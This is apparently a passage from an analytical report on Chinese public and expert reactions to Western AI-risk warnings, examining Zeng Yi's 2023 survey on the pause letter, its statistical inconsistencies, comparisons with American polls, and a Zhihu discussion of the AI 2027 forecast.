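Fourteen searches in Chinese, covering all four events, found no 2023 article by Xinzhiyuan, and so no reader comments on WeChat or on reposts. Such comments may exist, but without them there is no basis for saying how Xinzhiyuan's readers responded to the warnings.

Anyone who does find an article will need to check whose reactions it quotes. A Chinese report on foreign news may quote posts by 网友 ("netizens") who are actually English-speaking Twitter users. Those posts are part of the coverage, because an editor picked them. Chinese readers' own comments would appear below the article, though the account's operator may have chosen which ones to show.

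*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) reports that Xinzhiyuan has millions of followers but gives no figure for 2023.

Chinese specialists, whose opinions are easier to trace, disagreed about the pause letter. Several experts in mainland China and Hong Kong supported it and thought AI was advancing "too fast", according to the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*, while some practitioners complained that it sowed fear.

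### The survey of 566 people

The best evidence on wider Chinese opinion that spring is an online survey by Zeng Yi's group, which asked people about the pause letter within a week of it making the news. By 4 April, 566 people from most of China's provinces had answered anonymously. The Center for Long-term AI's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) gives the results as percentages.

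| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 27.39% | 155 |
| Pause all research on large models for six months | 5.65% | 32 |
| Do not pause | 30.57% | 173 |
| A pause would not work | 29.51% | 167 |

These answers account for 527 people. The written results do not explain what the other 39 thought.

The 32 respondents in the second row wanted more than the letter's signatories did. Their answer is close to the redian.news headline, in which all AI labs suspend research. Nearly five times as many respondents chose the letter's actual demand when given both options.

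The researchers added the first two rows together and reported 33.04 per cent in favour of a pause against 30.57 per cent opposed. That narrow lead depends on leaving out the people who thought a pause would not work. Some of them may have favoured a pause but doubted it would work, and others may have opposed it. The researchers grouped them with the opponents when listing people's reasons, and by that count 60 per cent of respondents did not back a pause.

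Some supporters worried that nobody could see inside models such as GPT-4 or explain their output, while others worried about misuse, unemployment or a loss of control. A few of the fears, including threats to human existence and the enslavement of humanity, resemble the extinction warnings that came later. Supporters also thought that AI was developing too fast for regulators, who did not yet have effective methods. The researchers did not report how many people gave each reason, so it is unclear how many respondents worried about extinction.

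Many opponents thought that the benefits of large models outweighed the drawbacks, or that China could develop and govern AI at the same time. Others thought a real pause was impossible. One called the demand for a pause "just a show", much as GeekPark's editors had compared the letter to performance art. Another group rejected the pause because they were less impressed by AI than the pause's supporters were. They thought large models were overrated and would never have the powers that people feared, and some did not want national investment to favour the technology.

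Respondents agreed much more about regulation, with 90.81 per cent saying that an ethics, safety and governance framework should be mandatory for every large model used in "social services". (The phrase is probably a translation of 社会服务, which can cover services to the public in general, not only welfare.) Even among the 173 opponents of a pause, 82.66 per cent wanted a mandatory framework.

The question was easy to say yes to because the researchers did not specify what the rules would contain, who would enforce them or what burdens they might impose. A pause, by contrast, would obviously hold back anyone building a model. The result does show that most people who rejected the pause were not against regulation as such. But the researchers also concluded that these opponents saw mandatory rules as the key to solving the problem, without having asked them that.

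That conclusion is close to Zeng's position. In the Wen Hui Bao interview a month later, Zeng told Shen that the six-month pause was only a suggestion, but that trying it would be much better than making no preparations. He also said that AI governance was no longer an optional exam question but a compulsory one.

The sample was also optimistic about AI. About 84 per cent expected continued work on large models to benefit them personally, and 86 per cent expected it to benefit society. Only about 79 people did not expect it to benefit society, but 187 supported one of the two pauses, so at least about 108 supporters must have expected a benefit. A Xinzhiyuan reader could therefore have been enthusiastic about AI and still agreed with the letter.

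More recent polls also find the Chinese public optimistic. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents considered AI more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45 per cent of Americans. The magazine warns against taking such answers at face value, because an outsider may not be able to tell optimism from fear in people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s.

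### Errors and gaps in the survey

The researchers define one figure, 45.71 per cent, in two incompatible ways. They first describe it as the share of people opposing a pause who worked on large models, and later as the share of people working on large models who opposed a pause. The first definition makes the opposition look like an industry lobby, while the second means that just under half of the people in the industry were against the letter.

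The second version fits the arithmetic better. No whole number of people out of 173 opponents comes to 45.71 per cent, but 32 out of 70 does. A group of 70 also fits the finding that 81.43 per cent of large-model practitioners wanted mandatory rules, which would be 57 people. If 32 of 70 practitioners opposed the pause, those 32 made up less than a fifth of its opponents.

The researchers also say that 0.15 per cent of participants considered large models dangerous as a tool of competition between nations, which cannot be right as written because 0.15 per cent of 566 is less than one person. The figure may be a share of something else, such as the written comments.

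Some of the groups were probably very small. For example, every respondent from psychology and cognitive science supported mandatory rules, and 23.52 per cent of them expected AI to be bad for society, which is consistent with four people out of 17. With a group that small, the unanimous support for rules is weak evidence of what Chinese psychologists think.

None of these slips changes the main result, but the lack of information about recruitment is more serious. The researchers do not explain how they found their 566 respondents or how many people ignored the invitation. If the link went out through their own contacts, it would have reached many people who already worked on AI or its ethics. The sample is consistent with that, since about one respondent in eight worked on large models and 92 per cent had heard of such models before taking part. The results should not be read as the views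 of the Chinese public, or of people who follow a popular WeChat account.

Zeng had signed the pause letter himself, so he was not neutral either. There is no sign that his group inflated support for the letter, since two thirds of respondents did not back any pause. His position could still have affected who chose to answer.

The survey also covers only one of the four events. It closed four weeks before Hinton's departure and eight weeks before the extinction statement, and the researchers did not ask about Yudkowsky's essay. They also did not report how many respondents had read the letter or where respondents had heard of it. Even if many of Xinzhiyuan's followers took part, it is impossible to identify their answers or tell how an article affected them.

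### Comparison with American polls

Americans seemed keener on a pause than the elite Chinese students in a poll reported by *Survey*, a Jamestown Foundation article. *Survey* also cites Rethink Priorities, a research group, which estimated that 51 per cent of American adults would support a pause and 25 per cent would oppose one. A version of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Survey*, adds results from the pollster YouGov, which found 58 to 61 per cent of Americans in favour, depending on the wording, and 19 to 23 per cent against.

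The 51 per cent support in the Rethink Priorities estimate is not directly comparable with the 33 per cent in Zeng's survey, because almost a third of Zeng's respondents chose the answer that a pause would not work. Among people who were clearly for or against a pause, 52 per cent of Zeng's respondents supported one, compared with about two thirds of Americans in the Rethink Priorities estimate, which is a smaller gap. Part of that gap could come from who answered, because Rethink Priorities was estimating the views of adults in general and many of Zeng's respondents worked on AI.

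### The Zhihu discussion of *AI 2027*

Some readers' reactions are on record in their own words from a discussion two years later. On 4 April 2025, the day Xinzhiyuan published its article on *AI 2027*, someone asked on the forum Zhihu what people thought of the forecast. The thread had 155,480 views, 238 followers and at least 36 answers when *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* recorded it.

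Many contributors objected that the forecasters had cast China as the antagonist, and one called the report "full of anti-China sentiments". The same person asked why former OpenAI employees would hate China when, by the commenter's figure, 28 per cent of the company's staff were Chinese immigrants. Some went further and wanted the Chinese government to take a harder line with the United States or to "reunite with Taiwan".

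Others argued about the forecast itself. One contributor accepted that AI might progress quickly, but questioned the assumptions about how hard it would be to make AI reliably pursue what people want (alignment), and warned against keeping the most advanced models closed. Two others dismissed the report as "semi-science fiction", possibly written to influence American policy. Another was critical but took it more seriously than most, because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had proved accurate.

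The Zhihu discussion was unusually lively. A Chinese-subtitled excerpt from an interview with two of the forecasters had 844 views and no comments on the video site Bilibili, and a blog post on Tencent News had one comment. But even the Zhihu discussion had only about one answer for every 4,300 views. The people who answered had stronger feelings or more time than most readers, and those who didn't answer may have thought something quite different.

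Duff gives a more favourable picture of how Chinese audiences receive Western warnings about AI. He examined 61 Chinese sources on four such texts, including *AI 2027*, and found that 85 per cent took no position on what they reported. He describes the general pattern as "serious, sympathetic engagement". But most of this evidence is about writers and editors, and a neutral article could be widely read without convincing anyone.

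Duff quotes one Zhihu user who was plainly alarmed. The user compared humanity to passengers in the back of a car who are still discussing where to eat, unaware that the front has already gone over a cliff. The comment shows that not everyone on Zhihu was annoyed about China, but it is only one example.

The Zhihu thread is a poor guide even to what Xinzhiyuan's readers thought of *AI 2027*. The analysts believed that the thread's contributors were responding directly to the English report. Xinzhiyuan's editors had removed China from their version of the timeline, so anyone who read only that version had little reason to complain about an anti-China bias. The analysts recorded no comments under Xinzhiyuan's own article that could show what its readers thought.

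It is even less useful for 2023, because neither Yudkowsky nor the signatories of the extinction statement accused China of anything. The mood had probably changed by 2025 as well. Duff suggests that DeepSeek's success early that year helped make advanced AI a more prominent subject in China. Someone who read about the race in April 2025 could see China as a serious competitor, and so may have found its role as the villain more irritating.
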